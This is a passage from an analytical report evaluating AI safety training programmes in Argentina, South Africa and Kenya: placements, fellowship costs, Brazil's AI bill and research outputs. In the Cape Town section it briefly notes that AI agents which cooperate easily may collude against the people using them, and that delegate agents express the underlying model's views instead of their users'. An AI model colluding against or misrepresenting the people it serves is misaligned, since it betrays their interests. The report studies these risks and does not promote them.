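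BAISH names three of the employers: Apart Research, Equistamp and 80,000 Hours. In its appeal, it also lists ten posts without saying which it counts as placements.

| Post | Employer's base | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Research manager lead, Apart Research | Remote organisation | Research management |
| Research engineer, Equistamp | United States | Research |
| Product engineer, 80,000 Hours | United Kingdom | Operations (software for a careers charity) |
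| AI enablement manager, Epoch AI | United States | Operations |
| Lead research scientist, Poseidon Research | United States | Research |
| Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford | United Kingdom | Research |
| Unspecified, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | United States | Unknown |
| Technology fellow, Institute for Progress | United States | Policy |
| Director, CEGIA | Brazil | Policy |
| Professor, University of Buenos Aires | Argentina | Research and teaching |

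The first three posts match the employers that BAISH names, and none of them is in policy. The other two placements may or may not be on the list. Some of the ten people are probably advisers whom the hub never placed. For instance, the professor may be Sergio Abriola, who advises BAISH and teaches computing at the university.

Nine of the ten employers are foreign or fully remote. BAISH does not say where the employees are based, so the list cannot show how many left Argentina.

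### Twenty people or twenty places

BAISH also says it helped 20 members into outside fellowships and training programmes. It lists eight places at ML4Good, four each at MARS and SPAR, and two each at ARENA and Cambria, which add up to 20. It then names CLR, Algoverse, CORDA, Iliad and an Apart fellowship on secure program synthesis without giving numbers. If at least one member went to each of these five, BAISH's members have filled at least 25 places.

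The figure of 20 is probably the number of people, some of whom attended several programmes. Sprejer, who directs BAISH, says on his website that he is also an AISAR scholar, an Apart fellow and a BlueDot course facilitator. Alternatively, BAISH may have added up only the programmes with numbers, in which case it has undercounted. A list with one line per person would show which explanation is correct.

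None of the 20 numbered places is a job. Twelve are at ML4Good, ARENA and Cambria, which run short intensive courses. SPAR is a three-month, part-time online programme that offered more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round. Participants can also have to pay for a place. In Manifund's *Decoding Logic*, an independent researcher from Argentina asks donors to pay for one in Algoverse's 2026 cohort. These programmes can be useful training, but their participants are still working towards a relevant role.

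### Where fellows go next

Few programmes publish what their participants went on to do. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the largest outside attempt to find out, analyses 647 alumni of nine fellowships that Clay expected to lead directly to jobs. The fellowships include MATS, a large technical research fellowship, and the programmes of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ERA and Apart Research.

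Clay found that 139 alumni, or 21.5 per cent, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done both. His figures for the nine fellowships add up to 665 alumni, 18 more than the actual number of people, presumably because some people are counted under two fellowships. A funder who added up the fellowships' own totals would therefore count some people twice, as with BAISH's places.

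The programmes come at different stages of a career. Of MATS alumni, 6.9 per cent went on to another fellowship, compared with 20.2 per cent of ERA's. Thirteen people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, which is mildly encouraging for the four BAISH members who got into SPAR. Another 13 had moved between GovAI and ERA.

Clay considers it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni took another fellowship after one that should have led to a job. One reader replied that some people need three months of funding and mentoring to change careers and others need six, which seems reasonable. We can't tell from the figures who is right, because a second fellowship may be a useful extension or a sign that nobody was hiring.

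He also estimates that 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety, but he did so quickly, with AI tools and without a formal definition of safety work. A bigger problem is that Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, and only 40 per cent of the other half had stayed, the true figure would be 60 per cent. As Clay points out, people are also less likely to list junior programmes, so he has probably undercounted earlier training of the kind that BAISH's members do.

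The 80 per cent figure would be a poor guide to BAISH's 20 members in any case. Apart is the only organisation on both lists, and Clay does not break down the results by country, so the average could hide a low rate among Latin Americans.

### Straight to an institution abroad

Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship skips most of these intermediate steps by placing people from anywhere in the world with an established organisation for three to six months. Impact Academy's *Call for Grant Applications* lists the hosts as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Conjecture, FAR.AI, the Mila institute in Quebec and the British AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The fellowship covers living and research costs and provides mentoring and a boot camp.

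Impact Academy's selection is much stricter than BAISH's. For the 2025 fellowship, it asked applicants for a strong background in machine learning and either a year of software engineering at a leading technology firm or an equivalent academic record, such as first-author papers. High marks in science tests or competitions helped. It particularly encouraged applications from people in underrepresented regions and told those who lacked some of the qualifications to apply anyway.

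Impact Academy's *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes the scheme as fully funded research for exceptional scientific talent. Impact Academy says the placements are full-time and in person, and that hosts may keep fellows on afterwards. These announcements contain no results because they came out before the first placements, which were due to start in February or March 2025. The important unknowns are how many fellows the hosts hired and where those fellows lived a year later.

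The fellowship at the British institute appears to be a shorter route to influence than anything in Buenos Aires, because fellows work inside a body that tests frontier models for a government. A SPAR participant at home would still have to find an employer. But the fellowship suits people who are already accomplished, and it has a limited number of places.

### Do these routes drain local talent?

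One objection to both programmes is that they help a region's best people leave. Gelves's difficulty finding an experienced co-director in Colombia fits this. Emigration may also explain BAISH's shortage of senior people, but a two-year-old hub would be short of them even if nobody had left.

The size of the loss depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Argentina loses little when a programmer who would have written software for a foreign client tests models for a foreign client instead. It is a real loss when someone leaves who would have taught at a university or advised a ministry. By this test, Impact Academy's fellowship carries the greater risk, because people with first-author papers are the ones who could have supervised students at home.

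Defenders of these routes reply that people can work remotely, come back later or mentor from abroad. The evidence is best for remote work. Sprejer holds an Apart fellowship and De Leo works part-time for a YouTube channel about AI risk, and both still run the hub. But BAISH gets only the hours left over from their other work, and a shortage of hours is one of its main complaints.

There is no evidence on whether people who move away later return. Impact Academy's placements are short enough for fellows to go home afterwards, but the chance of a permanent job with the host gives them a good reason to stay.

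A few examples support the idea that emigrants mentor others. Araujo co-founded Condor Camp and now works for a foreign think tank, and Sprejer co-founded LANAIS, a network launched in June 2025 to connect people across the region. LANAIS describes Latin American efforts as often isolated and underfunded. It planned career guides and a public database of researchers, which could help a ministry find a specialist wherever that person lives. However, I know of no count of how often emigrants mentor anyone, and a few founders are not a representative sample of those who leave.

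University posts would probably do more to keep knowledge in the country. *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Abriola, 2024) sets out a mostly theoretical course on the safety of advanced general AI systems, including how such systems form goals. A lecturer with a permanent post can repeat a course like this every year without asking a donor for money. But this is only one course, and Latin America still has no university laboratory devoted to technical safety research.

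### One main funder

The four grants in BAISH's list and AISAR's grant total $137,500. Coefficient Giving, under its present or former name, gave $89,500 of this, or 65 per cent. It was also Condor Camp's main known funder. The region's national science councils fund AI research in general but have no programmes specifically for safety, so a group that loses Coefficient Giving's support has few other funders to approach.

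Dependence on foreign philanthropy also makes it harder for a group to be taken seriously in its own country. A university or ministry may not want to appear to serve someone else's agenda, particularly when the money comes from American donors close to effective altruism. Critics could point out that BAISH's introductory course follows a foreign curriculum and requires good English, and that none of its seven listed works is about a specifically Argentine problem.

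Brazilian officials already talk about AI in these terms. Correio Braziliense's *Governo aposta em formação para autonomia tecnológica em IA* (2026) quotes Hugo Valadares of the science ministry as saying that Brazil would not be a "digital colony". Luiz Alves, a director of the Instituto Atlântico in Fortaleza, compared offers of computing time in return for knowledge to the mirrors that colonisers traded for brazilwood. Neither was talking about safety programmes, but AISAR offers students a stipend and computing time paid for by an American funder. It could easily draw the same criticism, even though the research BAISH lists is public.

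The institute's new laboratory shows that governments can afford to do this themselves. It received R$13.8 million through a federal agency, and R$4 million of that will pay for 50 research scholarships at universities in the north-east. Each scholarship comes to R$80,000, or about $16,000 at five reais to the dollar, which is close to what AISAR may have cost per scholar. The scholarships are for AI research in general, so a safety programme would still have to persuade the ministry to give its subject a share.

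The Brazilian government also works with foreign partners. Its AI plan includes a supercomputer in Rio de Janeiro that it will run with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, and it expects to train 3,000 professionals during the five-year partnership. Foreign help seems to be acceptable when the state has negotiated the terms, so safety programmes have a reason to seek a university or ministry as a partner early.

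### Brazil's AI bill

BAISH's governance think tank is still only a plan, so there is little in Argentina whose influence on policy could be tested. Brazil is a better place to look for such influence because it has the most developed AI bill in the region, PL 2338/2023, and Condor Camp was training Brazilian students while Congress worked on the bill.

The Senate approved the bill in 2024. It sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and recruitment, prohibits AI in autonomous weapons, and requires reports of serious incidents. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it in March 2025 and gave it to a special committee. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur who drafts the committee's opinion, expected to finish by the end of that year.

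In May 2026, Ribeiro said he would remove the risk levels from the text and leave that classification to regulators (Folha de Pernambuco, *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*). In June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because the opinion was unfinished and needed discussion with the Senate (TNOnline, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). By July, the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

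On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached. The elections have since passed without a visible change. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an article by the paper's automated newsroom, reported that the Chamber's record showed neither an opinion nor a voting date on 5 November. If the deputies amended the bill, it would return to the Senate, and most of the law would take effect only two years after publication.

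Peru already has binding AI rules, and Chile, Colombia and Mexico have bills. These rules and bills also draw on the European Union's AI Act and deal mainly with harms from systems in use. None has a provision on loss of control or sets a threshold of computing power above which a model faces extra duties. If people from catastrophic-risk programmes had shaped these texts, some of their main concerns would probably appear in them. Brazil's bill does mention systemic risk and general-purpose models, but so does the European law it draws on.

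No Latin American government has an operating AI safety institute either. Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" that would do technical and advisory work but not regulate. It has no legal mandate or budget. Brazil's government is further along with its own plan. In August 2026 it announced a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, with about R$50 million over two years, according to TNOnline's *Governo lança plano de IA que inclui supercomputadores, nuvem brasileira e parceria*. The centre is to do research that can inform safety standards, which makes it the region's closest equivalent to a publicly funded safety institute.

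No public evidence links any provision of the bill, or the plan for the centre, to anyone trained by BAISH, AISAR or Condor Camp. AISAR's scholars could not have contributed to the Senate's text, because the first of them started after the vote. BAISH was founded only in the year of the vote. Condor's earlier students could have contributed, but Condor's published results concern careers and student groups.

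The Chamber has not yet settled its version. If Ribeiro leaves regulators to classify risks, their staff will make many of the important decisions. None of the ten posts on BAISH's list is at a regulator. The new centre in Minas Gerais will also need researchers, and a job there would put a former student much closer to Brazilian safety standards than another fellowship abroad would.

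## The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town: paid research with mentors abroad

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems behave towards one another and towards people when their interests partly conflict. It covers dangers such as collusion between AI agents, and tools that could help people reach agreement. From January to April 2026, ten fellows of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship researched these subjects in Cape Town, with a stipend, free housing and mentors from foreign institutions such as MIT and Google DeepMind. Impact Academy, by contrast, sends its fellows to an established institution abroad.

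The organiser, AI Safety South Africa (AISSA), is a small team in Cape Town. Separately from the fellowship, it has built tests of AI agents for the British AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and paid for the work.

### From introductory courses to paid research

AISSA began as a local group called AI Safety Cape Town. Its founder, Leo Hyams, a machine-learning engineer who also takes contract work, describes its focus as "global catastrophic risk from advanced AI". Its strategic director, Benjamin Sturgeon, spoke on technical safety research at a 2023 student event, Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*.

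For newcomers, AI Safety South Africa offered two 12-week courses in mid-2025, one on alignment and one on governance, both online and in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg and Pretoria. A ten-week course covered the economic effects of AI. Two of its introductory courses had more than 100 participants each, according to the fellowship's appeal on Manifund. According to the same appeal, Hyams helped at least ten people move into AI safety, including a software engineer at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellow. The appeal gives no figure for how many of the ten had taken a course.

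Meetings were much smaller. AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025) lists 15 attendees for talks on steering a language model, cheaper tests for AI agents, and what South Africa might borrow from the European Union's AI Act. A fellowship with a stipend is an obvious response to the funding worries at Condor's South African camp, at least for the few who win a place.

AISSA ran the fellowship day to day and relied on partners for much of the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, provided money, research direction and mentors from its network. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was the academic base. The programme's method came from PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety and whose parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence. The foundation already knew this method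 because, as its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* explains, it supports a cooperative AI track within the PIBBSS fellowship. Lambda, a cloud computing company, provided processors, and more money came from two grant-makers, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### One applicant in a hundred

The organisers announced the fellowship in September 2025 and closed applications about three weeks later. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places and invited anyone from outstanding undergraduates to professors changing field. More than 1,000 people applied. AISSA thought 12 to 15 fellows would be ideal, because fellows learn from one another and make contacts, but it had money for only six when it appealed for donations. Ten took part, about one in 100 applicants.

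This was a strong response for a new programme. AISSA said the applicants included authors at leading machine-learning conferences and people from Oxford and Stanford, so judging what the fellows would have done without the programme is as hard as it is for Anthropic's fellows. AISSA could get a rough idea by asking the twenty or so applicants who narrowly missed selection what they did in 2026.

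The programme opened with a retreat, and the fellows then worked on their own projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* names eight senior mentors, including Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. None of the eight has an African affiliation. Research managers in Cape Town gave the fellows career coaching and helped with their projects. One manager, Claude Formanek, was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town who had published at the main conferences.

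This division of labour seems sensible, because a professor in Pittsburgh can tell a fellow which question is worth asking but will not notice when the fellow has been stuck for several days. It would also suit Bogotá and Buenos Aires, where senior people are scarce, because a good doctoral student can do much of the local supervision.

On 27 March the fellows shared their work with researchers at Stellenbosch University at a workshop that AISSA held with the university's Policy Innovation Lab. The fellowship ended with an evening of talks and posters at the University of Cape Town. More than 80 guests came, several times the attendance at AISSA's ordinary meetings.

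### What the fellows produced

The fellows' topics varied. Omer Abead designed a benchmark to test whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Akash Kundu studied whether models cooperate more readily with models that seem similar to themselves.

Kundu's topic builds on the idea that an agent facing a near copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models this with a similarity score between 0 and 1. At 0, a player who changes strategy expects nobody else to change, and the stable outcomes are the ordinary Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by switching alone. At 1, the player expects everyone else to switch too. Full cooperation becomes the only equilibrium when the score is above one half in one of the paper's games and above two thirds in another. Whether this is desirable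 depends on the setting, because two agents that cooperate easily may also collude against the people using them.

The best-documented project is Habermolt, by Joseph Low and Oscar Duys. It is a public website where AI agents take part in debates on behalf of people who lack the time. A user's agent first interviews the user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposals. The site then picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule based on how many agents prefer each proposal to each of the others. Users can correct anything their agent wrote, and the site recalculates the result.

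By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) used this material to test how well the agents represented people. They measured how similar in meaning the opinions in a debate were, with 1 as the closest match. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745. Opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words.

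Low and colleagues favour the explanation that agents express the underlying model's views instead of the user's. They also argue that differences between users cannot explain the whole gap. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people willing to sit through one may well hold more distinctive views than people who leave everything to an agent. Randomly assigning the same users to one method or the other would settle this.

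A second test compared ten ways of producing the final statement across ten debates. Two language models scored how well each statement represented the participants, by comparing it with a simple summary from a single model, and rated how practical the statement was on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Preferred to the simple summary: first judge | Second judge | Practicality: first judge | Second judge |
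|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own voting | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Single model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly practical. The first judge's scores support this conclusion, but the second judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as the voted one and far more practical. With only ten debates and no ratings from human users, it is still unclear whether making a statement more practical must make it less representative.

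The third finding is the most damaging to the idea of AI representatives. Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion that a site-hosted agent had submitted for them. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys admit that they first designed the revision feature as an afterthought and now consider it the most important part. They think people do not bother to check their agent when nothing depends on the debate's result. This suggests that Habermolt has yet to affect a real decision, and they do not claim that it has.

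Two people built and tested all this within about five months of the fellowship's start, and they published the unflattering results along with the code. *HABERMOLT* is on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper also shows what a distant mentor can contribute. Its co-author Michiel Bakker of MIT had helped develop the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that writes consensus statements for human groups and is the closest model for the statements Habermolt writes. Low and Duys probably could not have found such a supervisor in Cape Town.

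### What ten fellows were meant to cost

In its appeal on Manifund, AISSA puts the cost of one fellow at about $20,500 and gives each item as a percentage. The table converts the percentages to dollars.

| Planned item | Share | One fellow | 6 fellows | 10 fellows | 15 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipends | 46% | $9,430 | $56,580 | $94,300 | $141,450 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 | $12,300 | $20,500 | $30,750 |
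| Research managers | 9% | $1,845 | $11,070 | $18,450 | $27,675 |
| Fee to the charity that holds the funds | 8% | $1,640 | $9,840 | $16,400 | $24,600 |
| Reserve | 6% | $1,230 | $7,380 | $12,300 | $18,450 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 | $6,150 | $10,250 | $15,375 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 | $2,460 | $4,100 | $6,150 |
| Meals, retreat, office, overhead, souvenirs | 14% | $2,870 | $17,220 | $28,700 | $43,050 |
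| **Planned total** | 100% | $20,500 | $123,000 | $205,000 | $307,500 |
| **Actual spending** | | unknown | | unknown | |

The multiplication assumes that every cost rises in proportion to the number of fellows. Stipends and flights do, but one manager can supervise several people, so 15 fellows would probably cost less than the table suggests. However, the budget has no line for the mentors' time, and it probably omits some of AISSA's staff costs, since AISSA had $117,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy.

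When it made the appeal, AISSA had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The pledge depended on AISSA raising a further $35,000, although AISSA expected the foundation to drop this condition. The grant and the pledge together would pay for six fellows, and ten would have required another $75,000 at the planned rate. The public appeal raised little of this. Hyams's account on the site shows donations of $2,530, about an eighth of the cost of one fellow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may have supplied most of the difference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement does not give the final cost and refers readers to a separate impact report.

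The computing budget of $410 per fellow is less than 1% of the roughly $60,000 that Anthropic allows each of its fellows. Lambda's donation presumably made up some of the gap, and a project like Habermolt requires little computing because it mostly uses inexpensive models through ordinary interfaces. The budget would rule out research that requires training large models.

AISAR in Buenos Aires is a closer comparison. It cost about $12,800 per scholar for about as many hours of research, spread part-time over six months. Cape Town cost $7,700 more per scholar, which is more than accounted for by its housing, its flights and a higher stipend. Most of AISAR's scholars already lived in Buenos Aires, so its organisers did not have to house anyone.

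### An international cohort or local training

The fellowship aimed to make Cape Town an international centre for AI safety research. It also aimed to help Africans enter the field and to meet the demand for safety researchers at African universities. The appeal lists both aims among its goals and does not rank them.

*Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing for job seekers with an AI-generated summary, stated that at least 30 per cent of the fellows would be from South Africa. The ten fellows came from eight countries: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The Cooperative AI Foundation does not say how many came from each. If each fellow counts towards one country, every country had at least one fellow, and the other two fellows could have come from any of the eight. The cohort therefore had two to four Africans, and at most three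 South Africans. AISSA met its target only if both of the other two fellows were South African.

The organisers argue that Cape Town offers a high quality of life for less money than hubs in Britain or the United States, and that it is open to researchers who struggle to get visas for those countries. The second point is persuasive, given the residence rule for Anthropic's fellowship. Foreign fellows still needed visitor visas, though, and the organisers would help with extensions but would not sponsor anyone. An international cohort also gives South African fellows colleagues and contacts they could not find at a meeting of 15 people.

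Foreign fellows may fly home in April and leave little lasting benefit in South Africa. At least seven of the ten fellows came from outside the country, at a planned cost of at least $143,500. The same money would pay for 11 local scholars at AISAR's rate. They might have been less accomplished on average, but more of them would probably have stayed and taught others.

Cape Town did keep research managers who now have experience of supervising a cohort, and the listing mentioned possible further posts at the university's new AI safety hub. PIBBSS will also run a fellowship in the city for about 20 researchers from November 2026 to February 2027. It will pay the same $3,000 a month and is mainly for people with doctoral or postdoctoral experience. PIBBSS welcomes applicants from all countries, and its announcement sets no quota for Africans and does not mention AISSA. This supports the argument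 that Cape Town can attract international programmes, but it is weaker evidence that they will train people from the region.

Whether the 2026 fellowship did so depends on where its African fellows live and work a year later. The foundation published its account in June, two months after the programme ended, and does not report any later jobs. Low and Duys both describe themselves as senior software engineers at the petition website Change.org. Those jobs fit their interest in public participation but are not obviously in AI safety, and may predate the fellowship. With only two to four African fellows, one person's move to London would change the regional result considerably.

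### Paid work for the British institute

AISSA's work for the AI Security Institute did not require bringing anyone to Cape Town. The institute's bounty programme pays outside teams to develop new tests of what AI agents can do. According to the appeal on Manifund, Hyams led a team of four that completed four bounties. AI Safety Cape Town's *Community Update* says the team worked on "autonomous capability evaluations", which test how much an AI system can do without human help.

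Jaco du Toit, a computer scientist with a master's degree from Stellenbosch, was one of the two people who presented this work. He had attended Condor's South African camp in November 2024 and joined the bounty work within about two months. He is an unusually clear example of someone moving from a newcomers' event to a relevant role, though he was already qualified and had begun an online safety course before the camp.

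In 2025 AISSA also won $134,000 from the institute's Challenge Fund for research on the science of evaluations. This is more than its general grant from Open Philanthropy and would cover six fellows at the planned rate. Regional groups rarely earn such a large sum from a government for technical safety work. Neither the bounties nor the award required the team to move to Britain, so this route avoids the emigration that worries critics of fellowships abroad. However, a foreign government still provides the money and sets the questions, and a team needs to be fairly skilled before it can compete.

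*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, is a good example of AISSA's research in this area. (The appeal calls Hyams the lead author, but the conference page lists him third of four.) Testing an agent on long, realistic tasks is expensive, so the team designed short artificial tests of simpler abilities, such as persistence and adaptability, and checked whether these predicted performance on SWE-bench, a demanding software engineering test. Scores on a simple adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, where 1 would be a perfect match, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One useful test took about ten steps, compared with hundreds for many of the others.

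If these results hold up, an institute with a small budget could screen many models cheaply and save the long tests for the worrying ones. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so even unrelated tests can correlate strongly. The highest of several correlations is also likely to overstate the true relationship. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct only within large margins of error. A harder test would be to predict the scores of models released after the paper, and especially to identify those that are unusually good or bad at long tasks for their general ability.

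AISSA's account of the bounties and the award supports the third of the five steps, since an institute that pays a team for tests is seeking its expertise. The fourth step would require the institute to run the tests on a model or use the findings in its own research. AISSA does not claim in its appeal that the institute did either, or that it changed how it evaluates models. A government body can pay for a good test and never use it, perhaps because newer models have made it too easy. The best place to look for AISSA's tests would be the institute's own reports on models. The first clear case of influence would be a developer delaying a release because of one of the tests.

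## The ILINA Program and Kenya's part in international AI safety talks

The ILINA Program trains Africans to do research on AI safety, mainly on its legal and policy side. It is based in Kenya, the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of governments that compare ways of testing AI models. An ILINA graduate could brief the diplomat who represents Kenya in the network, and the diplomat could use the research there. ILINA's researchers and the diplomat have spoken at the same event at least once, but there is no known link between ILINA's research and a decision by Kenya's government.

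### A seminar mostly about American and European rules

Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, is a doctoral student at Cambridge and a lecturer at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi, according to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. ILINA's 2024 call for applications refers to two earlier years of seminars and fellowships, which suggests that the program began in about 2022. In 2024 it still covered animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. By 2026 its fellowship had a governance track and a technical track, both mainly about AI.

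The programme begins with a seminar of about 12 weeks. In 2024 undergraduates could take only the seminar, in Nairobi or online. *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, by Abungu, sets out the 2025 edition, which had nine classes on governance followed by three on research. The first two classes explain how computers and deep learning work. The third covers whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and its optional readings include some by sceptics. Participants then study companies' safety policies, audits and evaluations, and how much evidence a government needs before it imposes stricter rules. For the class on evidence, they read about safety cases, in which a developer has to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

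The remaining governance classes cover control of advanced chips and training data, what outsiders should be able to learn about a model, and who is liable when AI causes harm. One reading on liability is about a passenger who brought a claim against Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed him about fares.

Abungu warns participants that the seminar refers mostly to the United States and the European Union. They read from eight articles of the EU's AI Act, but judging by their titles, none of the compulsory governance readings is about an African law or institution. This focus is reasonable because the leading developers are American and many countries borrow from the European law. Still, a graduate wanting to advise a Kenyan ministry would have to learn the local law elsewhere. Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, according to the International Science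 Council (2026).

The three research classes cover how to choose a question, review the evidence, and write up and promote the result. They prepare participants for the fellowship, where each fellow has to produce a project.

### Selection, supervision and pay

Fellows attend the seminar and then work on their projects for several months, mostly from home. In 2024 they had to set aside at least five hours a week for the seminar and 20 for the project, according to the One Health and Development Initiative's *Application Open for ILINA Fellowship 2024*. Applicants needed to have an undergraduate degree or be about to finish one. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing for the 2026 edition with an AI-generated summary, adds that governance applicants should have a background in social science or the humanities. Technical applicants need quantitative and Python programming skills.

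ILINA promised direct mentorship in its 2024 call but did not name the mentors or say how many fellows it would take. This makes it hard to judge how selective the fellowship is or whether its supervision compares with that in Cape Town.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per fellow | $3,500 | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| Length of project | 3 months | 4 months | not stated |
| Pay per project month | $1,167 | $1,250 | $3,000, if the project lasts 4 months |

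The increase between 2024 and 2026 mostly reflects a longer project. ILINA pays $1,250 a month, about twice what AISAR pays in Buenos Aires for the same weekly hours.

In an undated appeal on Manifund, Abungu asked donors for enough money to pay each fellow $12,000, which he compared to the pay at other fellowships on existential risk from AI. Over four months, this would match the Cape Town fellowship's $3,000 a month. The appeal was $79,950 short of its goal, which is enough to pay six fellows at the proposed rate and leave $7,950 for travel to conferences. The $72,000 for those six stipends would pay 14 fellows at the 2026 rate, so the higher rate makes sense only if low pay is keeping good people out or forcing them to neglect their projects. Abungu gives no evidence of either, although a strong law graduate in Nairobi plausibly has better-paid options.

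He writes that ILINA has a "creditable record" of helping Africans join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but he gives no names or numbers. One supporter, Tzu Kit Chan, described his reason as "betting on the founder". People often fund small groups for this reason, but it gives an outsider little evidence of what the fellowship achieves.

### From persuading governments to advising them

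The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invites governance projects on preventing catastrophic or existential risks. One suggested question is how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about the existential risks of highly capable AI, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at almost all cognitive tasks. Another is what those governments can do to steer AI development towards safety. Applicants could also study how existing legal standards might prevent a catastrophe, or how to stop people using AI for large biological attacks.

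An earlier paper, *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), makes the case for this kind of work. It argues that a Global South country could play a part in the development of highly capable AI that pursues goals people did not intend, particularly if developers need to train models in that country's physical environment. It recommends that skilled people try to convince policymakers there to support rules to prevent a global catastrophe. Abungu works on the same subject, and ILINA's 2025 questions raise similar issues.

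ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas for 2026, starting with a new one, African AI policymaking. Fellows might turn evaluation results, or data on how AI affects African countries, into recommendations for governments. They might also study how far American policy and geopolitics limit what those governments can do. The second area, also new, covers what countries that borrow from the EU's AI Act should change to suit their own capacity and goals. Another new area is threat modelling for conditions specific to the Global South, which means working out step by step how a harm could come about there.

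The 2025 question was mainly how to make officials worry, while the 2026 track also covers what they should do. Research on what to do is much more useful to a ministry, because an official drafting a policy can use a recommended clause or a comparison with European law but has little use for a paper on how to make officials more concerned.

ILINA has kept its original aims, however. It wants African governments to regulate AI "in ways aligned with AI safety objectives", and its threat modelling area focuses on harms that would not occur without frontier AI. A study of an older credit-scoring system that discriminates against farmers would probably not fit that area. The misuse area is broader, since it includes surveillance, censorship and risks in health care. The 2026 fellows work on their projects until November, so it is too early to look for any effect on policy.

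### Where two ILINA scholars published

ILINA's 2024 call mentions alumni who went on to further training through a research fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the AI Futures Fellowship and a programme at Animal Advocacy Africa. CSER lists Abungu as an adviser to the AI Futures Fellowship, so a place there is weaker evidence that outsiders rate ILINA's graduates highly.

Grace Chege, a Junior Research Scholar at ILINA, wrote an essay on open-access AI for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. She presented it at a webinar in February 2025, and Brookings published the transcript as *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). She uses "open access" to mean any way of sharing a model, from letting customers use it over the internet to releasing its components. Wider access can improve safety because more people can examine a system and hold its developer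 to account.

Chege's main point is that African researchers cannot rely on frontier developers to share with them. The developers decide on their own what to share and with whom, and governments that see AI as a matter of national security may stop them from sharing at all. The American government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 supports this concern. Her second concern is the shortage of resources, including computing power and electricity.

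The second person, Gathoni Ireri, studies how policy can reduce the risk of AI manipulating people. According to her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, an American publication, she has a psychology degree from a university in Kenya, is a Junior Research Scholar at ILINA and works as a research assistant at the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative. This is a relevant role, the second of the five steps, and she did not have to leave Africa for it.

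Neither record proves that the fellowship worked, though. ILINA calls its fellowship participants Junior Research Fellows, while Chege and Ireri are Junior Research Scholars. They may have been fellows first, but their profiles show only that they held positions at ILINA.

In May 2025 Brookings also published an article by Abungu, Joanna Wiaterek and Chinasa Okolo on building regional capacity for AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), which proposes an African safety institute, cites the article. The citation shows that other researchers read ILINA's work, but it does not show that decision-makers use it. Okolo also ran the Brookings project that published Chege's essay, so one contact helped bring about two of ILINA's best publications.

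### What Kenya's seat consists of

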